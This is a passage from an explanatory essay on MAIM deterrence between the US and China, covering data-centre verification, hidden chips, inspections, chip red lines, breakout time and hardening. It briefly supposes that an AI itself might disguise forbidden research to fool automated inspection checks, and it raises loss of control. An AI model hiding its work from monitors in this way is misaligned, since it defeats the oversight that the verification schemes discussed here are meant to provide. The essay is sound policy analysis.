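This design has a serious gap for MAIM because it is meant to catch the results of secret work when they leave the data centre but does not directly prevent the work. Thousands of AI systems could spend months inside designing their successors and send nothing out until they had finished. Cankaya and colleagues are also studying taps on the cables between the chips, which could reveal more of what happens inside.

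Inspectors might also misread what they saw. A common proposal is to forbid large training runs but allow inference, which means running a finished model. But AI systems also run inference when they do research. As *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains, if a model is capable of forbidden research, inspectors must make sure nobody uses it for that. Users, or the AI itself, might disguise the work to fool an automated check, much as people trick chatbots into answering questions they should refuse.

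Existing tools for detecting AI training are not ready for the regime. Ansari reports that software has distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, but only when the data centre's owner cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an owner trying to cheat.

Some of the privacy technology already works on a small scale. The law and policy site Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how organisations could inspect each other's code and then run it on private data without revealing the data. The demonstration relied on hardware that supports secret computations. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that such protection did not yet work across several AI chips, whereas leading models need thousands.

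According to the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, a serious effort could within a few years make it possible to verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres. One verification scheme would need purpose-built hardware in those data centres and a separate data centre, which both sides had checked, to run private calculations.

The effort to build verification has been small so far. About 40 people attended what Cankaya calls the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In November, American, Chinese and other researchers published *US-China Verification of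 Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study of what the two countries could hope to verify. Even with the tools ready, inspections would require governments to let inspectors in.

### Chips that nobody declares

Even perfect checks on declared chips would miss a recursion run on undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. A data centre a tenth of that size has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or supermarket's, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container.

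These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice, though a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They count 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and suspect that outsiders could not trace the owners of roughly a million of them.

Intelligence agencies may do better, since these figures come from public research. How much the missing chips matter depends on how many a recursion would need, which nobody knows.

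### Can a threat win the inspections it depends on?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade a rival to accept inspections. David Abecassis of MIRI calls this argument circular, because the threat may not be credible without inspections. He warns that if a state won inspections by threatening other assets instead, those inspections would need the utmost scrutiny before anyone could trust them. A government that admits inspectors under duress has a strong incentive to mislead them.

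Hendrycks and Khoja describe a gradual path in which deterrence begins with each state's own spies and hackers and develops into international verification. They argue that wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating, and that states won't hurry to build the tools for this without a strong reason. Fear of sabotage could give them one. For example, a rough threat based on espionage might get inspectors into one data centre, and what they learned there would make the next threat more precise.

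This could work, because a threat doesn't have to be accurate to make inspections attractive. Suppose a state running an ordinary AI project thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival will mistake the project for a recursion and attack, doing 100 units of harm. Its expected loss is 10. Inspections would leak secrets worth 4 but cut the chance of a mistaken attack to 2%, reducing the total expected loss to 6, so the state is better off letting the inspectors in. A state that really was running a recursion would have more reason to refuse, and its refusal would make the rival more suspicious.

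But if the state puts the chance of a mistaken attack at only 5%, it loses less by keeping the inspectors out. With these invented numbers, inspections are worth accepting only if the chance is above 6%. The process that Hendrycks and Khoja describe can therefore start only if a government already fears that its rival might attack on poor evidence. Neither government shows much sign of this fear. If it did take hold, the two governments would be negotiating in the conditions that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

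### Drawing the line at the chips

Abecassis's alternative is an earlier red line, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres.

The chip industry is a good place for such a line because it depends on a few companies, including TSMC, ASML and the three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could already track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed. They judged only the technology and did not study whether laws, companies or national pride would get in the way.

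*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement from MIRI, illustrates how strict an early line might be. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training, restricted dangerous research and tracked chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires monitoring of groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk only if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, ten times the draft's limit.

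Countries would give up a lot by stopping. People could keep using today's safe AI applications, but they would have to wait for any benefits larger models might bring to medicine or science. Countries would forgo more as AI improves, so governments may become less willing to stop even as they grow more afraid.

A halt to chip production would also favor the United States by preserving its large lead in computing power, so China would probably want the Americans to dismantle some of what they have. As a precedent for such cuts, Barnett and Scher cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries destroyed existing warships. That treaty limited Japan to a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, and Japan abandoned it in the 1930s.

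### Acting before a rival can break out

Barnett and Scher describe a world in which the threat of sabotage keeps AI development slow. They think its stability depends on how well states can see and sabotage each other's projects, and on breakout time, which is how long a state would need to advance secretly from the permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. Its rivals have to detect the breakout and respond within that time.

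Suppose a rival needs two months to notice a secret project, one to decide on an attack and one to carry it out. If a breakout takes three months, the rival is a month too late. If the two states had dismantled half their chips, and this doubled the breakout time to six months, the rival would have two months to spare.

States could also shorten their response time. Barnett and Scher cite the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory. They suggest that tracking all AI chips early would make secret data centres less likely later. They ask whether states could prepare the sabotage together, in some acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers".

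Lengthening the breakout time would be much harder once AI could do its own research. A state with such systems might break out quickly even with few chips, so Barnett and Scher think states might have to delete the systems and go back to weaker ones. But proving that nobody has kept a copy is very hard.

Barnett and Scher are unsure whether this world would be stable. They would prefer to use it as a step towards a coordinated halt, partly because it would not remove the danger of losing control of AI. Even if the United States and China no longer feared that the other would dominate them, both might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons.

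### Protecting data centres instead

Two RAND proposals would take the United States in the opposite direction. Mazarr's strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with the United States and China formally pledging not to attack each other's AI development. He would add better intelligence and enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part is resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing, hardening and defending AI infrastructure, with spare capacity in case an attack succeeds. He also wants all of society to prepare for AI-assisted terrorism and other dangers that he expects to build up gradually.

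Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, AGI Rideout, combines a more resilient AI industry with ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI might give an adversary. It aims to avoid strategic disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

These strategies have a practical advantage over MAIM because the United States could carry out most of them without China's permission. Data-centre owners also have ordinary reasons, such as fires and crime, to keep backups and improve security. The most useful measures for a MAIM regime require two governments that distrust each other to agree, and to keep agreeing while their companies compete.

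Each measure that protects a data centre from attack also weakens the threat of sabotage. Suppose the United States spread its largest projects across dozens of defended sites and kept enough spare chips to replace any it lost. China might then be unable to stop an American recursion, even if it noticed in time. In that case, mutual vulnerability would have ended without either country accepting MAIM or formally rejecting it.

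Whether that would be safer depends largely on how quickly AI advances. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, in many small steps, China would have time to catch up or adapt, and a protected American industry would give it less reason to attack. If recursive self-improvement produced a sudden leap, the same protection would help the leading state dominate. Protection would also make it harder for outsiders to stop an AI project if its owner lost control of it.

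Each side might also misunderstand the other's precautions. Chinese officials who saw Americans burying data centres would have to judge whether the Americans were preparing to survive an attack or to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat such hardening as evidence of belligerent intentions if a state also refused talks and inspections. Mazarr hopes that a pledge not to attack would make hardening less alarming, though he admits there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

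### Will AI projects stay easy to sabotage?

Distributed training may end the vulnerability even if neither government intends it. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. In one run, INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A saboteur would have no single campus to bomb, and inspectors would have many more buildings to find. But Meta's two-trillion-parameter model was 200 times as large, so it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the leading developers.

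Better algorithms and hardware also reduce the number of chips a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. *Against racing to AGI* argues that sabotage would do little to stop these improvements because they don't depend on huge data centres. Attacks could slow the most advanced projects for a while, but eventually a developer could pass today's best models without a large data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to be temporary.

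The leading companies are still building larger campuses, which leaves their biggest projects exposed. A bid for dominance would probably remain visible if it needed more computing power than any rival had. But a secret project that needed only a fixed amount would become easier to hide each year, especially if more countries learned to make advanced chips and the chips became harder to track.

A recursion could become small enough to hide from satellites before off-switches are widespread. Suppose a recursion needs a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and satellites can't reliably find a site with fewer than 10,000. If the number needed halves every year, a recursion could fit in such a site in 2033. If it falls by two-thirds every year, a recursion could fit in early 2031, before off-switches would be widespread even on the fastest schedule that Ansari cites.
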